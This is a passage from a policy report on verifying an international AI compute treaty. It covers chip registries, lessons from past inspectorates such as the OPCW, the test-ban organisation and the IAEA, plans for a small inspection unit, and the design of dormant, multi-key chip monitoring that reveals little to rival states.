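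An international registry would be the most useful for a treaty, but no government can create one alone. Governments can start national registries separately and combine them later if the registries identify chips and define transfers in the same way. Allies that want to stop smuggling could agree on those definitions now. For example, if Malaysia and the United States both recorded each shipment between them under the same chip identities, comparing their records would reveal within weeks any crate that left one country but didn't reach the other.

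## How to prepare inspectors and a secretariat

Confirming a registry entry requires someone to go into the building and count the chips. Under a treaty, inspectors would do this, and a secretariat would collect declarations, plan visits and keep the results confidential. No such body exists for AI. Three older ones, for chemical weapons, nuclear tests and nuclear materials, give some idea of how long it takes to set one up and how much of the work can be done before the treaty.

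### What has to exist before the first visit

Even when a treaty provides for inspections of private companies, each country usually has to pass its own law before inspectors can legally enter. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law to carry it out until October 1998. International inspectors didn't visit commercial American plants until 2000.

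Inspectors need procedures that settle in advance what they may open, copy or photograph, whom they may question, and what happens if the host refuses. Every party has to accept their equipment. They also need skills that few people have, and a secure place to keep what they learn.

The inspectors and secretariat also need funding. The Chemical Weapons Convention divides its costs using the United Nations' scale of contributions, adjusted for membership. That scale now assigns 22 percent to the United States and about 20 percent to China, so an AI agreement between those two countries that used it would split the costs almost evenly. Charging each state by its declared compute would reward states for declaring less, though it might seem fairer.

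### Chemical weapons: four years of work, six months' notice

Governments set up the OPCW Preparatory Commission on January 13, 1993, the day the chemical weapons treaty opened for signature. Its job was to have an inspectorate ready when the treaty took effect, though nobody knew when that would be. The commission divided the work into two phases, according to its *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997). In the first, a core secretariat of 123 people wrote procedures, drafted model agreements for inspected sites and bought equipment. The second would begin when the 65th country ratified the treaty, 180 days before it took effect.

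The 65th ratification came on October 31, 1996. A second budget of 30.4 million Dutch guilders (about $18 million) took effect that day, and the number of authorized posts rose to 229. In early January, 148 trainee inspectors began their course. The treaty took effect on April 29, 1997, and inspections began in June.

This is the closest arms control has come to a planned warning time. The commission could train inspectors in six months because it already had a training scheme, a laboratory and about 15,000 pieces of equipment. Its staff had checked each item against specifications the member states had approved, and several states had tested the major items themselves. Even so, with the money available, the commission had filled only 175 of its 229 posts by April 11.

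The slow pace of ratification was also lucky. The second phase could have begun as early as July 1994, and the treaty would then have taken effect in January 1995. OPCW records from December 1993 include a warning that an early start would strain the secretariat, especially in buying equipment, setting up the laboratory and training inspectors. The laboratory didn't open until September 1996. Because nobody knew when the treaty would take effect, the core secretariat had to keep going through 1995 and 1996, which cost about 52 million guilders ($32 million).

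Much of the preparation concerned secrecy. The commission planned two separate computer networks, one for confidential declarations and one for everything else. An OPCW index of its papers lists a secrecy agreement for trainees and a basic policy of three-year staff contracts. An AI inspectorate would also need two networks, and it should consider contract length more carefully. Short contracts bring in people with current skills, but they also send inspectors who have seen inside data centers back to the job market.

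The commission had 162 member states and decided by consensus, and after four years it still handed over a long list of unresolved verification questions. It also never agreed on a first budget for the permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose members adopted one a few weeks after the treaty took effect. OPCW's *Programme and Budget and Working Capital Fund* (1997) puts it at 88.9 million guilders (about $46 million) for eight months, with 405 posts. These included 140 inspectors from the first course, and another 71 were due in 1998. Payment was a problem from the start, and 97 states still owed the commission a total of 11.3 million guilders in mid-April 1997, over a third of the second-phase budget.

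### The test ban: a network without a treaty

The test-ban treaty's preparatory commission has been preparing for the treaty since November 1996. It built on a lot of earlier work, including the seismology that Vela had paid for. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes how experts from many countries had been meeting in Geneva since 1976 to design a shared monitoring system, which they tested in worldwide exercises. All three worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian institute whose main seismic station in 2000 became the first of the treaty's 337 planned facilities to be certified. By November 2021, 303 had been certified.

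The commission has been an expensive disappointment, judged by its original purpose. It has lately cost roughly $130 million a year and employed about 300 people. If it has averaged $100 million a year since 1996, the total is $3 billion. No inspector has ever made a real visit, because on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty takes effect. The staff have practiced instead, including in a five-week mock inspection beside the Dead Sea in Jordan in 2014.

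But the network works. It detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the secretariat quickly reported each of them to the treaty's signatories. National seismographs would have picked up these tests anyway, but the network added a common set of data, which China, Russia and the United States all received. It also supplied data after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and the Fukushima accident of 2011. These results seem to justify the investment in sensors, but hardly the investment in preparing for inspections.

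An AI verification body would probably produce fewer useful by-products than a nuclear test monitoring body. Seismometers that detect bomb tests also record earthquakes, but a network tap in a data center has few uses outside security and auditing. If no treaty came, the inspectors would need other work, such as counting chips for a national registry or following up suspicious location checks for an export agency.

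Long waits also erode expertise. The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, from a 1997 review of test-ban research, found that the United States had only a few experts left in infrasound, the low-frequency sound that explosions send through the air. The effort to monitor atmospheric tests had shrunk as the tests became rare after 1963, but the new treaty called for a worldwide infrasound network. At NORSAR, government funding fell for many years and has only recently returned to its 1999 level, adjusted for inflation.

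NORSAR's analysts matter because the test-ban secretariat distributes data and leaves each state to decide whether there has been a violation. The secretariat of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, makes its own assessment. The test-ban arrangement might suit an AI agreement between two great powers, neither of which would let an international official decide whether the other had cheated. Smaller states without their own analysts would have to rely on someone else's judgment.

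### Nuclear safeguards: an agency that already existed

The IAEA opened in 1957 and made its first inspections in 1962. For years it checked only particular reactors and materials that states had agreed to let it inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in March 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all their nuclear material. Negotiators finished a model agreement in 1971, and the first agreement based on it, with Finland, took effect in February 1972.

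The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) went from treaty to comprehensive safeguards in less than two years because it already had inspectors and a rulebook. Today it has fewer than 300 inspectors and spends roughly €150 million a year on safeguards. But in its early system, inspectors mostly checked what states declared, and they didn't uncover Iraq's large undeclared program until after the Gulf War of 1991. An AI inspectorate that visited only registered data centers would have the same weakness.

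| Body | Mandate | First working checks | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons commission | January 1993 | Inspections in June 1997 | 4 years 5 months |
| Test-ban commission | November 1996 | First certified station in 2000 | About 4 years |
| | | On-site inspections: none yet | 30 years so far |
| IAEA | 1957 | First inspections in 1962 | About 5 years |
| | | First comprehensive agreement in February 1972 | About 14½ years |

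In these three cases, new organizations took four to five years to begin routine checks, while an existing one expanded its job in under two. Three cases can't establish a rule, and none of these bodies was working under emergency conditions. But if warning time for an AI limit is a year or two, it makes sense to have a small organization ready that can grow, without keeping hundreds of inspectors on the payroll.

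### Today's institutes test models

The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up its predecessor. CAISI tests what models can do, often before release. In May 2026 it signed agreements to examine unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026).

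The US center for AI safety is in poor shape to take on more work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) calls it "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its officials have also been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials there. A foreign government would have little reason to believe findings that passed through the White House first, even though a president may reasonably want to coordinate AI testing.

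Jake Taylor, who helped set up the center in 2023, thinks its founders put it in the wrong place. Its evaluators needed to work inside the AI companies, but the team had neither the money nor the access. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) sees the same gap today.

Britain's AI Security Institute is much bigger. It grew out of a taskforce that the government gave £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Both bodies belong to an international network of similar institutes, which began in November 2024 with ten members and has run joint tests of models. China was not among the ten, so the network has no experience of checking anything with a rival.

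Inspecting a data center is a different job from testing whether a particular model is dangerous, which can often be done from another country over the internet. Inspectors check whether the building holds the chips on the list and whether those chips have done only the declared work. To do this, they open racks, read chip identities, trace cables, check seals and question technicians. The best people for the job would be network engineers, hardware security specialists, auditors and former nuclear inspectors, few of whom work at an AI institute. The two jobs overlap when an inspector re-runs a sample of the declared work, or when a limit requires a safety test on the finished model.

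### Bills that would create evaluators

Several proposals in Congress would add government or private evaluators, but for models, not hardware. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would give CAISI $100 million a year and a permanent basis in law. It would also license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, and require frontier developers to hire one, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That budget is on the right scale, since the OPCW's first eight months cost about $95 million in today's prices. But the draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and members of both parties opposed it. Trahan now has a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte's name on it.

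Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, and a discussion draft followed. The Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). It would also let CAISI require limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models." Compute is the most obvious input. To enforce a domestic limit on compute, someone would have to check how much each company used, which is the work a treaty inspector would do.

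Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues call that a very long wait, and given the pace of AI it is. But by the standards of the three older bodies, it is very little time to hire and train a new kind of inspector. The sponsors could still add a small hardware team to the bill. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text in the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

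A legal duty to inspect achieves little without the staff to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal for compulsory tests by CAISI, under which a developer could release its model if the testers missed their deadline. Each vacancy at CAISI would therefore make it more likely that a model is released before its tests are finished.

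### A first year for a small preparatory unit

A government could start with about 25 people. At $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $7.5 million a year, and equipment and travel might bring the total to $10 million. By comparison, the chemical weapons commission's 1993 budget was about $19 million in today's money.

The unit could begin inside an existing institution. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess how the government tests frontier models. These centers already have technical staff and secure buildings, and don't depend on AI companies for money. Starting at one of them would save a hardware unit months of clearances and construction.

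| Months | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Recruit; choose a practice rule, such as declaring every run above 10^26 operations; sign access agreements with two or three willing data centers | Written permission to enter |
| 4–6 | Draft procedures and try them at a small public cluster | A first manual, with a list of what went wrong |
| 7–9 | Inspect a commercial data center that has secretly broken the practice rule | Measured detection rates |
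| 10–12 | Teach a first course to 30 people; publish the revised manual | A roster, including future instructors |

Government laboratories and universities are the easiest hosts for the first attempt. A cloud company might volunteer to host the second in order to influence rules it expects to face.

The invented operator has 48,000 chips on its books. If it takes five minutes to open a server and read a chip's signed identity, checking every chip would take 4,000 hours. Four inspectors could instead pick 300 registry entries at random and ask to see those chips, which would take them under seven hours. If 1 percent of the registered chips had left the site, the inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. They should then pick slots in the racks and look for those chips in the registry, to find any that nobody declared.

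In the second exercise, the host should cheat. It might remove 500 chips, run an extra cable out of the building or falsify part of a log, without telling the inspectors which. The unit would record what they caught, how long it took and whom they wrongly accused. It should also measure what they learned by accident, which a company's lawyers will care about more than any other result. After the visit, each inspector could write down all their guesses about the host's models and customers, and the host could mark them.

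These exercises would show how many inspectors a real agreement needs. Suppose it covered 200 sites, and six inspectors visited each one four times a year for five days each time. That makes 24,000 working days a year. If an inspector can spend 120 days a year in the field, the agreement needs 200 inspectors, about as many as the OPCW planned to have by 1998. The assumptions are guesses, and the exercises would replace at least two of them, team size and visit length.

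The government should set up a roster of inspectors rather than hire 200 people now, because a roster would be cheaper. Its members would keep their ordinary jobs, hold security clearances and return for two weeks of practice a year. Anyone who works for an AI company could not inspect that company's competitors, which would rule out some of the best candidates for many sites. Later, the unit could hold joint technical exercises with experts from a rival country.

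### How to tell that it is failing

The first thing to watch is whether the unit has a signed access agreement within six months. Without one, it will spend its time writing papers about inspection instead of practising it. Only a minister or a law can fix that, and it is better to find out at that point than after a treaty. An agreement that allows only guided tours on dates the host chooses does not give the unit real access either.

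Losing staff to industry is harder to prevent. AI companies pay far more than governments do, and demand for people who can check AI systems is growing quickly. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) adds that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits. A unit of 25 that loses eight people in its first year would struggle, particularly if the eight include the only two who know how to tap a fiber-optic cable. Losses do less harm if the manual is good and the people who leave stay on the roster.

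A long manual that nobody has tested is the easiest failure to miss, because a unit can write one without leaving the office and it will look like progress in an annual report. A better measure of progress is how many pages changed after the last mock inspection. If none did, the host probably made the exercise too easy.

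## How to design monitoring that stays off and reveals little

If a treaty never comes, a government can send its trained inspectors back to their old jobs, but it can't withdraw a monitoring function from chips that other people own. The function exists from the day the chips ship, and whoever controls it may use it for something else, such as watching a critic's company or pressuring an ally in a trade dispute. This risk of surveillance creep can decide whether a tool is worth building. In the test for starting early, a 4 percent chance of misuse causing $200 billion in damage changed the answer to no. With the other numbers unchanged, safeguards would have to bring that chance below 2.5 percent to change the answer back.

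### Three precedents

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls. The US government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip. The government announced it in April 1993. Clipper encrypted calls strongly, but the government kept a copy of every chip's key. To decrypt a call, investigators had to collect one share of the key from each of two "key escrow agencies." Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the government won AT&T over by agreeing to buy many of the devices. The government pressed other companies by refusing export licenses for encryption it couldn't break.

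In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the encryption and disable the government's access. The think tank New America calls this the final blow to the proposal, which the campaign group EFF says was dead by 1996. Blaze thinks the proposal would have failed anyway, because a database of everyone's keys would have tempted thieves and because software was making encryption almost free. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists scholars' other explanations, including legal challenges and companies' fear of losing foreign customers.

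Splitting the Clipper key between two agencies did little to reassure critics, since the government still held both shares. But Clipper is poor evidence about abuse, because it was never used widely enough for anyone to abuse it. AI chip buyers have less choice than telephone buyers had, because software can't replace an H100 the way encryption software could replace Clipper. Chip makers could therefore impose a function that telephone buyers would have rejected, which makes the safeguards more important.

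A Greek case is closer to a dormant capability, meaning a monitoring function that stays off until agreed conditions are met. In early 2003 Vodafone Greece upgraded its telephone exchanges with software that included functions for court-ordered wiretaps, although Vodafone hadn't bought that option. From August 2004, unknown intruders used these functions to listen to about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, several of his ministers and an employee of the US embassy. Vodafone removed the intruders' software on March 8, 2005, two days before the Greek decree on procedures for lawful wiretaps took effect.

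*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis) explains that the missing option included a management program that would have let auditors compare active wiretaps with warrants and notice any without one. The regulator fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006, but by mid-2007 nobody had identified the culprits. *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (Spinellis, 2007) reports that Blaze saw the affair as evidence that built-in interception becomes an inviting target. The cryptographer Steven Bellovin agreed and stressed logging and procedure, both of which Prevelakis and Spinellis had found severely lacking.

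The wiretap case shows that a function its owner has never switched on can still do great harm, so anyone who ships one should include a way to audit it. The comparison with AI chips is limited, though, because the wiretap function existed to send copies of calls to somebody else, and a monitor for AI chips doesn't need such a channel.

In the third case, which is easy to overstate, news outlets reported in October 2024 that hackers backed by the Chinese state had broken into American telecommunications companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed in November that the hackers had copied information connected with court-ordered requests, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On The China-Linked ISP Hack*. Officials later told reporters that the wiretap systems were only "one of several targets," as The Record put it, correcting many people's conclusion that those systems had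 been the goal. A senior FBI official gave a similar account in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). In January 2025 the government still hadn't disclosed which systems the hackers had targeted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025).

The breach therefore doesn't prove that built-in access let the hackers in, but it does suggest that a foreign state will try to find out whom a government is watching, so a verifier should keep its own list of questions secret. A function that nobody uses may also get even less upkeep than the phone networks, which hundreds of millions of people use every day. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the government was warned of "perilous" weaknesses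 in the networks four years ago. After the breach, the Federal Communications Commission adopted new safeguards and then withdrew them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*, describes a bill that would replace them with voluntary standards.

### Who can switch it on

Suppose every new AI chip ships with a monitoring function switched off. The function starts only when the chip receives an order signed with at least three of five secret keys. The United States, China, Brazil, Switzerland and an international secretariat each hold one key.

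Any three of the five holders can start the function, which gives ten possible combinations. Any three can also block it by refusing, because only two are left to sign. Neither the United States nor China can start it alone, but the other holders can outvote either of them. In general, if an order needs k of n signatures, k holders can start the function and n − k + 1 can block it.

| Rule | Who can start it | Who can block it |
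|---|---|---|
| One key | The holder | The holder |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three |
| 4 of 5 | Any four | Any two |
| 5 of 5 | All five together | Any one |
| 3 of 5, including both the United States and China | Both, plus one other | Either of them alone, or the other three together |

Two rivals would probably insist on the last rule, which gives each of them a veto.

Requiring several keys also protects against theft. If a thief had a 10 percent chance of stealing each key over ten years, and each theft were independent, the chance of stealing at least three of the five would be about 0.9 percent. The thefts wouldn't be independent if all five holders kept their keys in the same model of safe. A 3-of-5 rule is also weaker if three holders are close allies.

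The keys offer no protection if someone other than their holders can replace the software that checks the signatures. Only Nvidia can sign new firmware for its current chips, so it could remove the signature requirement with a single update, and the US government might order it to do so. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, every firmware update also needs signatures from several parties, so keeping the monitoring off doesn't depend on the manufacturer alone.

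### Keeping the observer away from the off-switch

Some proposed mechanisms both check a chip's work and stop the chip if it breaks a rule. Baker and colleagues advise caution with these and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Devices that can't enforce anything would be safer still. A current probe or a tap on an optical fiber can't turn off a chip, no matter who controls the device. But anyone who took control of a gateway that carries all of a data center's traffic could cut off the building.

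Baker and colleagues also describe a usage license that gives the verifier "visibility but not veto power." A small group of the prover's own chips would issue the licenses, and the verifier would monitor all communication with this group. The prover could still license a hidden cluster, but the verifier would see the request. The main danger is sabotage, since destroying the licensing chips could eventually stop all the other chips from working. Baker and colleagues suggest storing spares in very secure places.

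Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argue in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* for hardware that blocks forbidden work, because AI could do so much harm that punishing the violator afterward would be pointless. This argument is stronger the faster a violation does damage. If a forbidden training run takes 90 days and the verifier notices it in the second week, more than two months remain in which to object. If the rule concerns what a finished model may do, even an hour's delay in detection might be too long. A limit on large training runs can therefore work without an off-switch. Leaving it out also removes the worst form of misuse, because someone who captures a device that only observes may steal secrets but can't shut down a country's AI industry.

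### From a log to a one-word answer

Monitoring can do less harm if the verifier never holds the records. The monitoring device can give the log of a chip's work to the chip's owner and keep only a hash of it, which serves as a cryptographic commitment. The owner can't change the log later without detection, and nobody can read the log from the hash.

A hash of the log alone can still reveal a simple fact. If a log contained only the number of chips in use, an outsider could hash every number up to a million and see which one matched. The device therefore adds a long random number to each log before hashing it, and the owner keeps that number with the log.

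Consider the invented operator with 48,000 chips. If they were all H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed, they could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, enough to break a limit of 10^26 on any single training run. In fact the operator's largest run used 6 × 10^25. Harack proposes combining commitments with a neutral data center that both sides oversee. A check could then go as follows:

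1. From January to March, devices record which calculations belong to which job. They leave the encrypted logs with the operator and send the verifier one combined hash a day. Ninety hashes of 32 bytes each take up about as much space as a page of text.
2. In April the verifier asks a question that the agreement allows: did any training run exceed 10^26 operations?
3. The operator brings the logs to the neutral data center.
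4. A program that both sides have read hashes the logs and compares the results with the 90 earlier hashes. If any log is missing or different, the operator fails the check.
5. The program adds up the operations in each run and compares the largest total with the limit.
6. The program releases a signed "no," and staff from both sides erase everything else.

| Party | What it learns | What it doesn't learn |
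|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The 90 hashes, and that no run exceeded the limit | The number, size or purpose of the runs; the code; the models |
| Operator | The question and the answer | Other operators' answers |
| Staff at the neutral data center | That a check took place, and roughly how much data the operator brought | What the logs say |
| Holders of the five keys | That monitoring was on during those months | The answer, unless the agreement entitles them to it |

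Petrie and colleagues note that similar records could support a negative claim, for example that a weather center's chips did no AI work in a given month. Sometimes the verifier also has secrets to protect. Harack gives the example of a test of whether a model understands biological weapons. The test might itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass. The program then has to hide the test from the operator as well as the model from the verifier.

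Even yes-or-no answers reveal a lot if the verifier can ask enough questions. After learning that no run exceeded 10^26 operations, it could ask whether any exceeded 5 × 10^25 and, if so, whether any exceeded 7.5 × 10^25. Each answer halves the range, so ten such questions would locate the largest run to within about a thousandth of the limit. The agreement should fix both the questions and how often the verifier can ask them.

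### Limits on reach and time

Baker and colleagues confine their scheme to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Petrie and colleagues would put their device only in powerful data center chips, never in personal computers. These limits keep small users out of the system, but one large data center may process the conversations of millions of people, so monitoring there also needs to be limited to narrow questions.

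The limits will also be hard to maintain. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 32,000 chips to train today, and that developers need two-thirds less compute each year. After three years, about 1,200 chips would be enough. Officials would have a good reason each time they lowered the threshold, and the system could end up covering universities that nobody had meant to include. Lowering the threshold should therefore require at least as many signatures as switching the function on.

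Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install a firmware update every three months or stop working. This expiry date would keep the rules current, but whoever signs the updates could also use it to force harsher rules on owners. If each update needs signatures from three of five key holders, any three could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues would reduce this risk by allowing any chip to return to one basic rule, such as a maximum cluster size.

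For a function that only observes, it is better if a missed renewal stops the monitoring and leaves the chips running. A monitoring order might last 90 days and then need three new signatures. A state with a veto could block the renewal in order to cheat, but its refusal would warn the others.

Expiry is a weaker safeguard when renewal becomes routine. In 2008 Congress gave an expiry date to Section 702, which lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. By 2024 Congress had renewed the law three times.

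### From stand-ins to real secrets

Some of the technology for narrow answers already exists. OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic tried it in a 2024 demonstration meant to let an evaluator test a model without seeing it and without showing the test to the model's owner. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the process. A researcher wrote the test using fake versions of the model and the data. Staff on both sides read and approved the code. An enclave, a part of a server protected by confidential computing, then received the model and the data, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

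The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest creating the test and agreeing to it.

The demonstration used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. Harack's description of it as a run on private data therefore overstates what was tested. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* concedes that the pilot did not achieve its main aim, which was for two organizations to protect their actual confidential assets. The procedure would have hidden a model's weights and the test data, but it left the model's design visible.

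A test announced in August 2026 used real secrets. The research institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts.

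*Double Blind Evals*, a technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), describes the remaining gaps. Gemini runs partly on proprietary code, and removing that code was too much work for the project, so AVERI accepted software that it couldn't fully inspect. Google's own service checked the evidence of what the enclave was running. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't conspire against them, but here the cloud provider also owned the model. An evaluator who mainly wants to keep test questions out of training data can reasonably accept this arrangement, but a rival state would be unlikely to, because it would suspect hidden functions even in equipment with fewer ties to the other side.

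### Checking that off means off

These pilots tested narrow disclosure but not dormancy. As far as public reports show, nobody has yet tested a dormant monitoring function on AI chips.

A chip's owner would first want proof that the function is off. Attestation can give outsiders a hash of the chip's software. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same program, anyone can compile it and compare the hashes. As Trask and colleagues point out in their 2026 report, one honest person who finds a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. But the method can't check the lowest layers of firmware, which chip makers keep closed, or reveal an extra circuit. Trask and colleagues answer that the closed firmware is the same for every customer, so a cloud operator can't use it to target one of them. That should reassure a company more than a state, which has to worry about all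 its chips at once.

A separate device is much easier to confirm as off, because an inspector can see that it isn't connected. Two governments could store finished probes and taps in a warehouse under both sides' seals. This would require no cryptography, but someone would still have to install the devices before monitoring could begin.

The other parties worry instead that the function won't start. If 2 percent of the devices failed unnoticed each year, almost 10 percent would be dead after five years. At the operator with 48,000 chips, that would be about 4,600, and the verifier couldn't tell whether they had failed by accident or the owner had disabled them. Regular drills would reveal these failures and any lost keys. But frequent drills at working data centers would make switching on the monitoring seem normal, so it would be better to hold most of them on test machines that the key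 holders own.

A dormant function also needs security updates, since attackers will keep improving while it is off. Someone could use any update to secretly add new functions, so outsiders have to examine each one as carefully as the original.

The hardest problem to test for is political pressure. A president who knows that monitoring can be switched on will face demands to do so in the next emergency. If foreigners hold some of the keys needed, officials can truthfully answer that they can't. Petrie and colleagues argue that a government bent on surveillance doesn't need special chips, because it could let only licensed cloud companies buy AI chips and order those companies to watch their customers. This is true, but that approach would probably take a new law and a public argument, whereas switching on monitoring already built into chips might take only a secret order. Designers could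 reduce that risk by making chips reject any order that hasn't appeared in a public log.

### Designed but not installed

Some critics doubt that these safeguards can work at all. Rohlf (2024) compares governance features in chips to the copy protection on films and games. Adversaries would have the chips in their hands, and Rohlf expects them to find and exploit any flaw, so the features would have to be nearly perfect. If every chip had the same software flaw, one cheap attack would defeat them all. The features would also be useless unless every sufficiently powerful chip had them.

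Rohlf was writing about enforcing export controls. Verification can tolerate more mistakes because other layers may catch what a chip feature misses. But this doesn't address the risk of misuse, since an intruder could use the same shared flaw to switch on the monitoring everywhere.

Petrie and colleagues propose two safeguards. They would keep the design simple and public, so that anyone can look for flaws, and build a device that sends nothing out without the owner's permission and can work in a building with no outside connection. An intruder who turned on such a monitor would find it hard to get any data out. This is a good defense against spying, but it would do nothing against an intruder who only wanted to stop the chips, which is another reason to leave out the off-switch.

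A more cautious policy would be to design some capabilities without installing them. Engineers would finish the circuit, build a few hundred test units and pay outsiders to attack them, but chip makers would leave it out of their products. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse come close to this position. They call for investment in tools that would give governments more options, and say they don't intend to prescribe particular interventions.

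This caution causes delay. A finished design could save much of the one to four years that Petrie and Aarne allow for changing the leading chips, but not the further 2.7 to 3.9 years before new chips displace the old ones. The risk of misuse is close to zero, however, because the circuit exists only in a laboratory.

That trade looks right for off-switches, which could do the most harm and aren't needed for a limit on training runs. Probes, taps and gateways can also wait for an agreement, because technicians could install them in data centers within months. The case for early installation is strongest for a forgery-resistant chip identity and a tamper-resistant operation counter, because nobody can add them to a chip after it leaves the factory. They also give a government little to abuse if only the owner can read the counter.

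## How to build tools a rival state will trust

A chip's owner may be content with a counter that only the owner can read, but a rival state would have to trust the counter's readings. The rival would also have to allow similar devices, perhaps of foreign design, into its own data centers. It may fear that a foreign device contains a hidden off-switch or sends secrets abroad, and that devices in the other country's data centers give false readings.

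In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, one of the company's AI chips. Nvidia publicly opposes back doors and kill switches, but a government that suspects the chip will also suspect that Washington can give the company secret orders. The allegation can do damage even if it is false. American lawmakers see the location checks that might follow from the Chip Security Act as a way to catch smugglers, but an official in Beijing could see them as a foreign feature that reports on Chinese data centers.

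China has also been moving to its own chips, which features built into American chips won't cover. Chinese chips would need their own features, which the United States would have the same reasons to distrust. Outside instruments such as power meters are easier to share because they can work with any chip, but engineers would have to calibrate them for each chip model. Kimpson's monitor, for example, used a single H200 as its baseline for normal work.

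### Why a state may refuse to be inspected

Two rivals can both want a limit and still fail to agree on how to check it. Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a later crisis or war. This tension is worst when a state can't learn enough from outside, and when banned and permitted work go on in the same building.

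Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared missiles with biotechnology. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and is easy to identify. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain many unrelated commercial secrets. Daley puts large AI clusters between the two. They are easy to see, but one cluster may serve a commercial product, a research team and an intelligence agency. An inspector who came to check the size of a training run could also learn how fast the country can mobilize its computing capacity and where the bottlenecks are.

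How much access a verifier needs depends heavily on the rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. In 90 days, about 320 H100s could reach the higher threshold and four could reach the lower one. A verifier checking for runs of 10^26 operations, which would take about 32,000 H100s in the same time, can ignore most small sites, but one checking for runs on four chips would have to look almost everywhere.

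Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan, and accept them because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. They would also support both countries checking compliance independently. Independent checks reduce the need to trust shared tools, but give each country a reason to spy more. A government less worried about extinction would probably want a higher threshold and fewer inspectors.

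### When a better monitor makes agreement harder

Daley claims that progress on one part of AI verification can make another part worse. A state that fears exposure restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival's politicians then demand more access, which increases the fear of exposure. Better AI speeds up this cycle because it finds secrets as well as cheating. The inspected state also has to worry about what a future system could learn from records its rival has stored.

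A technical improvement could prevent an agreement. Suppose, for example, that each government insists on at least an 80 percent chance of catching a secret training run and refuses any arrangement that would expose secrets worth more than $20 billion.

| Access | Chance of catching a secret run | Value of secrets exposed | Would both sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures and power readings from outside | 40% | $2 billion | No, too little assurance |
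| Inspectors read the full logs | 95% | $60 billion | No, too much exposure |
| A neutral data center checks the logs and answers yes or no | 85% | $15 billion | Yes |

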